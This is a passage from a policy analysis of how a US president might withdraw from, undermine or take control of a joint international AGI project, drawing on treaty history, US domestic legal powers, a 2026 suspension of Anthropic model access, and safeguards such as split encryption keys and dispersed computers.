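| INF Treaty | Six months | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| WHO | One year | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (second exit) | One year | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UN climate convention | One year | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
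| North Atlantic Treaty | One year | None by early December 2026 | – |

### NATO in 2026

On 1 April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering taking the United States out of NATO. European members had refused to send ships to reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the American war with Iran, and he spoke of his "disgust with NATO" (Zengerle 2026, *Explainer-Can Trump pull the US out of NATO?*). Many people expected him to announce a withdrawal in a televised address that night, but he did not, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

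There is no public sign that Trump has given notice since. A member that wants to leave NATO notifies the US government, which then informs the others, so Trump would be notifying his own government, but the other 31 members would soon know. At NATO's summit in Ankara in July, he recommitted to the alliance and endorsed a declaration supporting its mutual defence pact. In late November he met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Mar-a-Lago. The joint statement that Trump (2026) posted afterwards praised NATO's "record setting achievements" and promised that allies would benefit from new American arms factories, but did not mention leaving. On 2 December the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, attended a meeting of NATO foreign ministers and gave remarks alongside Rutte (Rutte and Rubio, 2026).

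No member has ever left NATO, so Trump may have held back partly because leaving would be such a big step. People usually give three more specific explanations.

One possible deterrent is the 2023 law, Section 1250A, which forbids a president to leave NATO without approval that Trump would have been unlikely to get. The law could have made leaving more trouble than it was worth, because he would have had to defy Congress during a war and then defend the decision throughout the one-year notice period. But the Justice Department already considers such limits unconstitutional, and Trump ignored a milder one when he left the Open Skies Treaty. The law was also in force when he threatened to leave NATO. It may have helped to deter him, but there is no public evidence that it did.

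Leaving NATO could also make it harder for American forces to use European bases, which they rely on for operations far from Europe. Rutte said that about 500 American planes had taken off from bases in Italy to support the war in Iran, and that most allies apart from Spain had largely kept to their agreements with American forces, according to The Straits Times' *NATO weathers another Trump storm but braces for more after Ankara summit* (2026). Many of these agreements are between two countries and might outlast American membership, but the host governments would have much less reason to be generous. This gives a president a serious reason to stay. But the Pentagon has reduced the forces it promises NATO in a crisis, and AP's *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside* (2026) describes its launch in June of a six-month review of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe. The administration evidently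 thinks it could manage with fewer troops there.

Bargaining explains the pattern best. At their 2025 summit, NATO members agreed to spend at least 5% of national income on defence by 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations gives Trump's pressure much of the credit for their higher spending, along with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before the Ankara summit, NATO officials showed Trump a chart called "The Trump Trillion" that credited him with $1.21 trillion in extra allied spending, including the increases during Biden's four years. NATO also announced more than $50 billion in arms deals at a defence industry forum in Ankara before the leaders met. The United States can win concessions like these every year by threatening to leave, but only while it is still a member.

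The bargaining explanation doesn't fully fit, because Trump complained in April about ships, while the rewards in Ankara concerned money. The explanations also overlap. The allies pay partly because they believe he might leave, and he may prefer bargaining partly because leaving would mean losing bases and fighting Congress. The episode shows only that a president who was openly disgusted with an alliance, and whose lawyers thought he could withdraw on his own authority, stayed in it for at least eight months after saying he might go. He has not been as patient with any of the agreements he could leave with fewer consequences.

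It also suggests that allies in a valuable joint AGI project might keep the United States in by making repeated concessions. A president could ask for weaker voting rules as easily as for higher defence budgets.

### Counting withdrawals

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, by some calculations, governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave an international organisation. Trump dropped his 2018 threats against NATO after other members sped up their spending. That year he also threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for mail between countries. The other members agreed to changes that lowered American costs, and he cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect.

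Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports for every exit from an international organisation from 1914 to 2022, and checked the reports against organisations' archives and other sources. They counted only formal organisations founded by treaty, with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Across 198 countries and 534 organisations they found 488 exits, of which 387 were voluntary withdrawals, or three to four a year. In the rest, other members suspended the country. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that the withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 organisations, and happened in 2% of country-years (one country in one year). There is no upward trend.

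How often the United States has withdrawn depends heavily on the definition. Leaving the INF Treaty would not count under a definition limited to organisations, because the treaty was not one. The *ExitUS Dataset* uses a much wider definition and finds more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew its support from an international agreement or organisation. The United States ends its support fairly often but rarely leaves a substantial organisation formally.

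Three of the statistical findings are relevant to a joint AGI project. First, about half of the countries that leave an organisation later return. UNESCO is the extreme case. The United States left it in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. This suggests that leaving often turns out to be less attractive than countries expected, though a country could return to an AGI project too late for it to matter.

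Second, countries are no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers than to leave others. This is some evidence that strict rules would not drive members out of a joint project, but it is not very strong. Governments choose which organisations to join, and they probably accept tough enforcement mainly where they already expect to obey.

Third, countries are more likely to leave when their power is declining relative to others. They have more to gain from a confrontation now than later, whereas a rising country can wait and renegotiate from a stronger position. If AGI made the United States more powerful, this pattern suggests it would try to rewrite the agreement rather than leave it. The allies would still lose out if they had to accept whatever terms it proposed.

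Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also conclude that leaving damages a country's reputation as a reliable partner with other governments and in financial markets. This is the most direct evidence that withdrawal generally harms the country that leaves. But their figures average over many countries, most much weaker than the United States. Investors who doubt a small country's promises can easily lend elsewhere, but they have fewer alternatives to American government debt, and American allies have few alternatives to American protection.

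### Whether voters object

A president might care more about voters than about bond markets. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas ran four survey experiments with Americans during Trump's first term to test how voters react to withdrawals from international organisations. In two of them, respondents chose between invented candidates whose personal characteristics and policies varied at random, including whether the candidate wanted to leave an international organisation. This let the researchers estimate how much that position alone affected respondents' choices.

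Candidates who wanted to leave gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats. In the other two experiments, respondents read short descriptions of a withdrawal. Support for leaving rose, mainly among independents, when the description said that leaving served American national interests.

For a Republican president, this means that announcing a withdrawal can be popular with the voters who matter most to him, at least at first. It also makes it less likely that "audience costs", the political damage from breaking a promise, would hold a president to a joint AGI project. The president would only have to say that leaving was good for America, as every president who has left an agreement has done.

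The experiments may understate voters' opposition to leaving an AGI project, and that opposition would help the allies. They covered organisations that most Americans know little about, and nobody lost anything when an invented candidate withdrew from one. Voters might react differently if leaving meant that companies ran out of memory chips and share prices fell by a fifth. Even in these surveys, a large proportion of Americans wanted to stay in organisations they considered flawed. Republican and Democratic administrations withdrew from formal organisations almost equally often between the Second World War and Trump's first term.

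### Analysis: why past costs are a poor guide

These cases almost certainly understate the cost of leaving a valuable agreement, because they exclude agreements that presidents stayed in to avoid the cost of leaving. Suppose a president could leave any of ten agreements, with exit costs of $10 billion, $20 billion and so on up to $100 billion, and would gain $35 billion from leaving each one. The president would leave only the three with the lowest exit costs. A study of those three exits would find an average cost of $20 billion, while the average for all ten agreements is $55 billion.

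Something like this seems to have happened in January 2026, when the United States left the lead and zinc group and kept most of its votes elsewhere. NATO may be one of the seven. On this view, the fact that no president has given notice to leave NATO is better evidence of how serious consequences affect decisions to withdraw than all the notices presidents have sent.

High costs do not always prevent withdrawal, however. In 2016 British government economists warned that leaving the European Union would make the country considerably poorer, but voters chose to leave. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, has since assumed that the decision will lower productivity by about 4% in the long run. People who wanted control over their own laws accepted the economic loss or did not believe the forecast. Both reactions seem likely in an American debate about giving allies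 such as New Zealand a vote on AGI.

Past withdrawals also differ from leaving an AGI project in a way that weakens the allies' position. No past agreement gave a departing state something that could make up for the penalty. Leaving the ABM Treaty allowed Bush to build interceptors, but two decades later the United States had only a few dozen of the main type. Leaving the INF Treaty allowed Trump to build missiles that took years to field. Neither weapon could replace a lost ally or supplier. A president who left a joint AGI project with a working model might be able to use it to design substitutes for Dutch machines, run the economy with less trade and intimidate the governments imposing the penalties.

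So if we judge by past withdrawals, we will underestimate both the cost of leaving an important agreement and what a president might gain by leaving this one. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Past withdrawals are better evidence about the first years of a joint project than about the months before AGI, because in the first years the United States would still need its partners and would have little to take with it if it left.

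Internal White House records from 2026 could help settle whether the prospect of losing bases kept Trump from leaving NATO. If his advisers told him that leaving would mean losing bases he needed, and he dropped the idea for that reason, then a large and immediate loss can restrain even a hostile president. If the records show that he never meant to leave, the episode is evidence about bargaining but hardly any evidence about deterrence. Historians will probably not see most of those records for years.

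A real test of exit penalties would need a president to leave an agreement that the United States depended on, after its partners had announced exactly how they would respond. Researchers could then see whether the partners carried out the threat, how much it hurt the United States and whether the president rejoined. The allies could run a smaller test before starting a joint AGI project by attaching automatic exit penalties to a shared computing centre or chip programme. That would show whether allied governments were willing to stop shipments to the United States, but only the real project could show how a president behaves when AGI is the reward for leaving.

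## What a president can do without withdrawing

A president who stays in a joint AGI project avoids every penalty for leaving it. The project's rules would still apply, but the president could break or neglect them, or use ordinary domestic laws against the staff and computers in the United States. The United States did something similar after the Second World War, when it stopped most of the atomic cooperation it had promised Britain, even though their agreement was still in force.

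### The Quebec Agreement

British scientists did much of the early research on the atomic bomb, but Britain could not afford to build the factories in wartime, and by early 1943 American officials were sharing less and less with the British. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, and they signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, begins with promises never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against third parties or tell them about it without each other's consent. Churchill also let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get from atomic energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian officials would oversee the work. The agreement had no end date and no exit clause.

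The veto on use became relevant once, on 4 July 1945, when Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee at the Pentagon that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that the committee "took note". The first test of a bomb came 12 days later. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes the consent as a blanket one for using atomic weapons against Japan, rather than approval of a particular target. Clement Attlee replaced Churchill as prime minister on 26 July, before the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

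American officials respected the clause by obtaining Britain's consent and recording it. But Britain wanted the same thing as the United States, so the episode doesn't show whether a British refusal would have stopped President Truman.

Roosevelt had made the agreement on his own authority and kept it as secret as the bomb. Most members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was, and officials told only a few congressional leaders about it in 1944. Asking the Senate to approve a veto over the bomb would have meant telling it about the bomb. After Hiroshima the bomb was no longer secret, but by then American officials were worried about how a public agreement with Britain would affect United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy.

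Even the executive branch had poor records of what Roosevelt had promised. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries decided to end it. After Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then asked for information that would help it build reactors to make plutonium. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant help with building plants. Attlee complained that the Americans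 were happy to cooperate on uranium, which benefited them, but much less so where Britain would benefit. Truman had therefore narrowed the promise by interpreting it, before Congress did anything.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it set severe criminal penalties for passing on secret data. Most members voted for it without knowing about the wartime promises to Britain. Churchill later said that the act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, had told him the act would not have existed if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. McMahon may have said this to flatter Churchill, but Congress could hardly have made an exception for an agreement it did not know about.

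Britain still had uranium under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, which split new ore equally between the two countries. By 1947 it had far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. That year Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper learned of the veto and demanded its removal. The administration reopened talks in November, this time after consulting Congress's joint committee on atomic energy. The resulting deal of 7 January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and dropped its consent clause.

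The United States then consistently got most of the available ore. Britain got information exchanges in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, and Arneson admits that Washington was more restrictive than the British would have liked. The new terms took the form of an agreed minute of the Combined Policy Committee. In 1946, American negotiators had rejected a British proposal to use the committee's minutes, saying they would have to report the new terms to the United Nations.

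Secrecy made Britain's veto possible, because the Senate would probably have refused it in 1943, but it also left Congress with no reason to defend the agreement. A later president could reinterpret the agreement without public embarrassment, and Congress could destroy most of its value by accident. Britain's position was also weak because it held no part of the bomb, whereas from the late 1950s it hosted missiles that it jointly controlled. Allies in an AGI project would be unwise to supply chips in return for a president's private assurances, as Britain did with its scientists.

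### When a treaty in force binds a president

A treaty that the Senate had approved in public would avoid some of these problems, but whether an American court could hold a president to it depends largely on how the treaty and related statutes are worded.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court let Texas ignore a judgment of the International Court of Justice, largely because each member of the United Nations "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice Roberts read this phrase as a promise that Congress and the president would take some later step, not as an instruction to judges. If the members of an AGI project merely undertook to comply with its votes, American judges would probably have nothing to enforce.

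*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) shows a way around this. Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, was facing trial before a military commission that George W. Bush had set up. Congress had authorized such commissions by statute, but only if they complied with the law of war. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the Geneva Conventions were part of that law and that Bush's commissions violated them. The Court did not have to decide whether Hamdan could have enforced the conventions without the statute, because Congress had made compliance a condition of the president's power.

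Congress could do the same for AGI by letting federal agencies use the project's models only as the founding agreement allows. A president who ignored an allied vote would then break an American statute as well as a treaty. Someone would still need standing to sue, and opponents would object that Congress had given lawmaking power to foreign governments. Hamdan's victory also lasted less than four months before Congress authorised new commissions and barred defendants from invoking the Geneva Conventions as a source of rights.

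### The 1989 opinion and the raid on Venezuela

Government lawyers have made a broader argument about treaties that are not self-executing. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of the Federal Bureau of Investigation To Override International Law* (1989), William Barr, who then led the office, concluded that FBI agents could seize a fugitive abroad without the other country's permission, even if the arrest violated the UN Charter's ban on using force against other states. This reversed the office's 1980 position.

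Barr reasoned that if courts can't apply a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out, whether to obey it is a political decision. Until Congress acts, he wrote, such treaties are "not legally binding on the political branches". He added in a footnote that a treaty does not automatically end when a president acts against it. On this view, a president could disregard one part of an AGI treaty and keep the American seat and votes.

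The opinion has limits that would help the allies. Barr did not address treaties that are self-executing or that Congress has put into effect by statute. He accepted that these have force in American law, though he thought the president could still denounce them. A president also needs constitutional or statutory authority for the action itself, so escaping a treaty obligation does not give the White House money to run a data centre or a right to take over someone else's.

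OLC relied on Barr's 1989 opinion for the operation of 3 January 2026, in which American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to the United States for trial. Bertrand and Cohen reported in *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn't constrained by US or international law* that OLC's memo built on Barr's work. The Justice Department released a redacted version on 13 January. In the memo, OLC declined to decide whether the raid would violate the UN Charter, reasoning that international law "does not restrict the president as a matter of domestic law". In an analysis of the memo, the Church of the Brethren traces those words to a 2002 OLC memo and notes that OLC cited the 1989 opinion alongside it.

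Pompilio's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (2026) says OLC concluded in the memo that the raid was consistent with international law. The passages quoted in Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* don't support that, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026) also says OLC avoided the question.

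The main reply, Just Security's *Maduro Capture Operation and the President's Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter*, argues that Barr confused whether a court can enforce a treaty with whether the treaty binds the president. Under the Constitution, treaties are the supreme law of the land and the president must execute the laws faithfully, with no exception for treaties that need a further statute. Barr's discussion of treaties was only four short paragraphs of a 22-page opinion.

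This reply seems right about the constitutional text, though *Medellín* gives OLC some support, since the Court said that a treaty of this kind is not domestic law until Congress acts. The reply may not matter much in practice, because officials follow OLC and the critics themselves say the duty may exist where no judge can enforce it.

The Venezuela memo concerned a foreign arrest, so applying it to AGI is an inference. OLC also accepted that American forces had to obey the law of war during the raid. Just Security suggests this was because OLC's protection of soldiers from criminal charges covers only acts that are lawful in war. If so, officials may take a treaty rule more seriously when breaking it exposes them to prosecution. Congress could create that risk by making it a crime to run the project's models in ways the agreement forbids.

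### Eighteen days in June 2026

A president might not need to break the agreement openly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut allied governments off from two American AI models by sending a letter to a private company.

The letter arrived on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the problem too narrow to justify a recall. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the company could not check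 the nationality of everyone using shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

The order made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy among the countries the order covered, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that people defending partner countries against cyberattacks were among those who lost access.

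The British government lobbied for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeats a newspaper report, based on a single unnamed source, that there was "zero chance" of one. The European Commission said that such controls should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*) and opened talks with the White House.

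None of these governments appears to have invoked a legal right to the models or to compensation. The Pax Silica Declaration, which Japan and Britain had signed, says only that signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. Trade agreements generally exempt measures that a government considers necessary for its security, and a trade dispute would have taken far longer to resolve than the ban lasted. Some European researchers quoted by The Decoder want to secure access through contracts and trade policy, but a contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped, because the company had to obey the order.

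The government restored access for American organisations first, letting some "trusted" ones use Mythos 5 again on 26 June (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been discussing access to Mythos shortly before the order, began testing it only in September.

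A writer for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials were worried about safety and did not set out to cut Europe off. On this reading, they used export controls because no better law was immediately available, and Americans lost the models too. This is plausible and fits the quick reversal. But it offers allies little reassurance, because a president who did want to exclude them could use the same letter.

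The legal basis was also uncertain. The government never published the order, but according to Just Security, its most likely statutory basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a strained fit for a model that stays on the company's own computers, because users receive its answers, not its weights. The order took effect anyway. Anthropic disagreed with it but complied the same day, and the government withdrew it before any court had ruled on its legality.

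### Domestic powers over a project on American soil

Export controls would affect a joint AGI project much more than they affected Anthropic. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. An order could therefore bar every German engineer and Japanese inspector from the American data centres and stop the project from sending new model weights abroad. The 2018 act exempts most of these decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court.

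Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The allies would own part of the project, so this power could arguably cover everything the project held in the United States. A freeze stops the owners from using or moving the property but normally doesn't transfer it to the government. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it.

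Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can require companies to put defence orders ahead of all others and can allocate materials and facilities. The White House could use this to give the Pentagon most of the computing time at a contractor's data centre while the allies' work waited. Priority orders do not give the president a general power to seize businesses, and in 1952 the Supreme Court blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no statute authorised it. The act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them.

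If the project were an international organisation, its legal protection might depend on the president too. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 protects organisations that the president designates from many lawsuits, and their property from searches and confiscation. The president can limit those protections by executive order, or revoke the designation for abuse or "for any other reason". Ronald Reagan gave the police organisation Interpol only some of the immunities in 1983, and Barack Obama extended them in 2009. A president could revoke an AGI project's designation and then send federal agents with a warrant to search its previously protected buildings.

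A president can also refuse visas and security clearances. The United States has refused visas to people invited to the United Nations, although its headquarters agreement with the UN requires it to let them reach meetings in New York. In 1988 the Reagan administration refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him.

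The administration was less successful that year when it tried to close the PLO's mission to the UN under a new anti-terrorism act. A federal judge refused to close it because Congress had not clearly said that the act overrode the headquarters agreement. So an agreement can protect an office against a later statute if the statute is ambiguous. The Arafat case is more worrying for an AGI project, because engineers who couldn't enter the United States could not simply move the data centre, whereas the UN could hold its debate elsewhere.

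### Weakening an alliance from inside

Inaction is among the most effective ways to disable an agreement. The North Atlantic Treaty's promise of mutual defence requires each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", so a president could respond to an attack on Estonia with only a statement of concern and claim to have complied. Section 1250A, the 2023 ban on leaving NATO, would not apply.

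A member can also withdraw its forces or evict its partners. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's joint military command and told the allies to remove their troops and headquarters from French territory. They were gone by April 1967. France stayed in the treaty throughout and rejoined the command in 2009. A country can evidently exert a lot of power over a shared facility it hosts without leaving the alliance, and under MacAskill's plan the United States would host half of the AGI project's computers.

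The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court by blocking the appointment of judges, which requires every member's agreement. The Trump administration began doing this in 2017, and in December 2019 the court fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case. The Biden administration continued the policy. The United States remained a member and kept its other rights. Any country that loses a case can now block the result by appealing to a court that can't hear the appeal.

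A president could use the same tactic against an AGI project. The American representative could refuse to approve inspectors or to appoint the experts who decide whether the project has reached AGI. Under MacAskill's rules, the United States would always have more than half the votes, so it could also vote down budgets for sites abroad while paying for those at home.

A president can sometimes withhold money that Congress has appropriated, although a 1974 law limits the power to do so. In August 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. A lower court ordered the administration to spend about $4 billion of it, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in an emergency ruling.

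Congress has had more success setting conditions on troop numbers. The defence act for 2026 bars the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days unless it certifies to Congress that the cut is in the national interest and that it has consulted the allies. That makes a large reduction slower and more public, but a president willing to give reasons could still carry it out.

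### Analysis: what a treaty or statute could block

Most of these domestic powers come from statutes, so Congress could exempt the project from them. A self-executing treaty could also exempt it, because when a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts apply whichever is newer. The treaty would have to state the exemption explicitly, since judges try to read the two as compatible if they can.

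| What the president might do | What treaty text could do | What a statute could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore an allied vote | Suspend the American vote and access to new models automatically | Allow agencies to use the models only as the agreement permits |
| Bar foreign staff or stop transfers of weights | Exempt approved staff and sites in self-executing terms | Exempt them from export controls and guarantee visas |
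| Freeze the allies' property | Prohibit it in self-executing terms | Exclude the project from emergency economic powers |
| Give the Pentagon priority on computers | Guarantee each member a share of computing time | Exclude the project's contracts from priority orders |
| Revoke the project's immunities | Grant immunities directly, as the UN's own convention does | Name the project and let only Congress revoke them |
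| Withhold money | Require payment in advance and cut the votes of members in arrears | Pay several years' costs into a fund outside the government |
| Refuse to make appointments | Let the other members fill the post after 30 days | Very little |

The immunities are the easiest to protect. The United States joined the UN's convention on privileges and immunities in 1970, and a federal appeals court has held that it is self-executing, so a president can't remove the UN's protection with an executive order. An AGI project has no obvious reason to accept weaker protection.

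It would be much harder for a treaty to stop a president from using export controls and emergency powers, because every administration would want an exception for national security. If the treaty let each government decide when its security was at stake, the exception would cover the cases the allies fear. A narrower exception might let the United States remove a named person suspected of spying, but require the other members' agreement to exclude a whole nationality.

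A president could also claim an exclusive constitutional power, especially over military uses of the models, that no statute could take away. A statute would still rule out the easier argument that Congress had already authorised the order. The statute would matter most to companies and officials deciding whether to obey. Anthropic complied within hours in June, partly because it had no clear law to cite.

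Neglect is the hardest to prevent by law, because a judge can order an official to admit an engineer but can hardly order the American representative to vote for a good budget. The treaty would need rules for what happens when a member does nothing. For example, last year's budget could continue until members agreed on a new one, and inspectors could stay in their posts until someone replaced them. The allies would have to put these rules in the founding text, because the United States could block any later amendment.

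## Whether split keys, dispersed computers and shut-off switches would hold

A president who ignored the courts and accepted the economic losses would still need a usable copy of the model and computers to run it on. Forethought's proposal therefore gives the allies physical control over parts of the project as well as votes. The founding countries would share the key to the model weights, half of the computers would be outside the United States, and each founding country's leader would have access to shut-off switches. MacAskill includes the shared key and the switches in case the United States seizes the data centres.

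### How a split key works

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can use it without a key, which is a long secret number. In a footnote, Forethought suggests dividing control of the key with Shamir's secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and Britain, Japan and Germany each get a share so that any two of them can recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and draws a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. Britain receives the line's height after one step, which is 10. Japan receives the height after two steps, 13, and Germany the height after three, 16. If Japan and Germany compare their shares, they can see that the line rises by 3 per step and go back two steps from 13 to reach 7. The other pairs can do the same. Britain alone knows only that the line passes through 10, and a line from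 any starting number could do that. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share gives no clue to the key.

Two points determine a straight line, but a curve with more bends needs more points. To require six shares, the computer uses a curve that depends on the key and five random numbers. Any six shares are then enough to recover the key, but five give no information about it.

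The founders would have to create the key jointly, because a single official who generated it could keep a copy. They would also need a new key after each use, since the machine that combined the shares would briefly hold the complete one.

### Six of nine founders

Under Forethought's rule, decrypting the weights would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, the same threshold as for their votes on major decisions. With nine equal shares, that means six founders, so the United States would need any five of its eight allies (56 possible combinations), and any four members could block decryption. But any six allies could also decrypt the weights without the United States (28 possible combinations).

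Each founder would hold an equal share of the split key, although the United States would have more than half of the votes. Six allies could therefore open a model even after the American representative had voted against deploying it. Washington would probably object to this. A simple solution would be to lock the weights twice, once with an American key and once with a key split among the eight allies, any five of whom could open their lock. The United States would still need five allies, and any four could still block it, but the allies could no longer open a model without the United States.

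The allies would give up a lot by agreeing to the second lock. Under the plain six-of-nine rule, they could keep using the model after the United States left, so a president who withdrew would leave them with a working AGI. With an American lock on the weights, their stored copies would be useless after a withdrawal.

If the United States left and withheld its share, the eight remaining founders would still need six shares, so any three of them, rather than four, could block decryption. If four founders lost or destroyed their shares, nobody could open the stored weights again. The treaty would need a procedure for issuing new shares while at least six holders were still cooperating.

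### The Thor missiles in Britain, 1958 to 1963

Britain's wartime veto over the atomic bomb existed only on paper, but from 1958 Britain had a physical veto over some American nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan agreed in March 1957 to station Thor missiles in England. The United States had wanted its own servicemen to run the sites, but this was politically difficult in Britain. Under the compromise described in Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles and the United States kept control of the warheads, as US law required. A British and an American officer each had to turn a key before a launch.

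Sixty Thor missiles went to four main bases from August 1958, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*, and all were out of service by September 1963. The American and British governments controlled the Thors jointly, whereas the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey came under NATO's supreme commander (Twigg and Scott, 2000). The Thors were at a high state of readiness during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Macmillan was inclined to use them diplomatically to avoid escalation, but they played no part in the settlement.

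The Thor agreement is good evidence that the United States will accept a physical veto when it needs something from an ally. The United States had no intercontinental missiles in service until 1959, and Thors could reach the Soviet Union only from bases such as those in England. Once it had enough long-range missiles, it no longer needed those bases. It could similarly stop needing its allies in an AGI project.

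The veto also covered only sixty missiles, while the United States had about 25,000 nuclear weapons by 1962. If Macmillan had refused, the president could have used any of the others. Allies in an AGI project would want a veto over the main American system, including machines in Texas or Virginia. Granting that would be a much larger concession than sharing control of missiles on British soil.

A missile is also hard to copy, and launching it is a single act, so an RAF officer who turned his key would have consented to one launch. A founder that releases its share of a key allows a model to run, and people can then copy the model or use it for thousands of purposes.

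### Weights in use

A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size. The split key therefore protects the weights only while they are stored or moving between sites. If six founders agree to run the model in an American data centre, whoever controls the building will have machines holding the decrypted weights and may not need the key again.

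The weights are vulnerable even before the founders vote on using the model. Training changes the weights continually, so the data centre that trains the model has to hold them in usable form for months. If that data centre is in the United States, the first working copy will be there too.

Better chips could narrow this gap. Some AI chips can already decrypt data inside a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that engineers designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and that the features don't protect the chip from physical attack. The features also did not yet cover the large groups of chips that a leading model needs, though Nvidia had indicated that it would add this coverage. A government that hosts the machines can examine them for as long as it likes,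 which makes it much harder to defend against than a dishonest cloud company.

The founders could also make permission to run the model temporary. For example, the machines would need fresh approval every week and would erase the weights if it didn't arrive. Four founders could then stop a model that was already running, as long as the machines enforced the rule. The protection from the split key would therefore depend on how well the founders controlled those machines.

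### What a departing United States would keep

MacAskill would keep half of the project's computers in the United States, partly to make the US government more likely to join and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there, and the supply is easier to expand, than in other likely founding countries.

Keeping half the computers abroad would help the allies, who could then run the model themselves if the United States left. It would do less to restrain a president who already had working weights on the American machines. That president could run about half as many copies as the whole project could, which might be enough to replace officials and soldiers.

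Even if the safeguards worked and the United States left with no usable weights, it would still have its half of the computers, most of the American staff and what they had learned about training. The split key wouldn't cover the training code, the data or the record of failed experiments unless the founders encrypted those too. Forethought expects the project to hire one or more companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so many of the people who knew how to build the model would probably live in the United States.

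Nobody knows how long retraining an AGI would take, so the figures below are invented. They assume the original training run took 100 days on all of the project's computers.

| What the United States has | Time to retrain |
|---|---|
| Half of the computers and the original method | 200 days |
| Half of the computers and a method that needs a third less computation | 133 days |
| The better method, plus an equal number of private American computers | 67 days |

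The private computers matter a lot, and a president could use domestic powers to obtain them. The government could also build more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt centre would take twelve. An allied embargo on chips might leave new data centres without any, but it would not affect computers already in the country.

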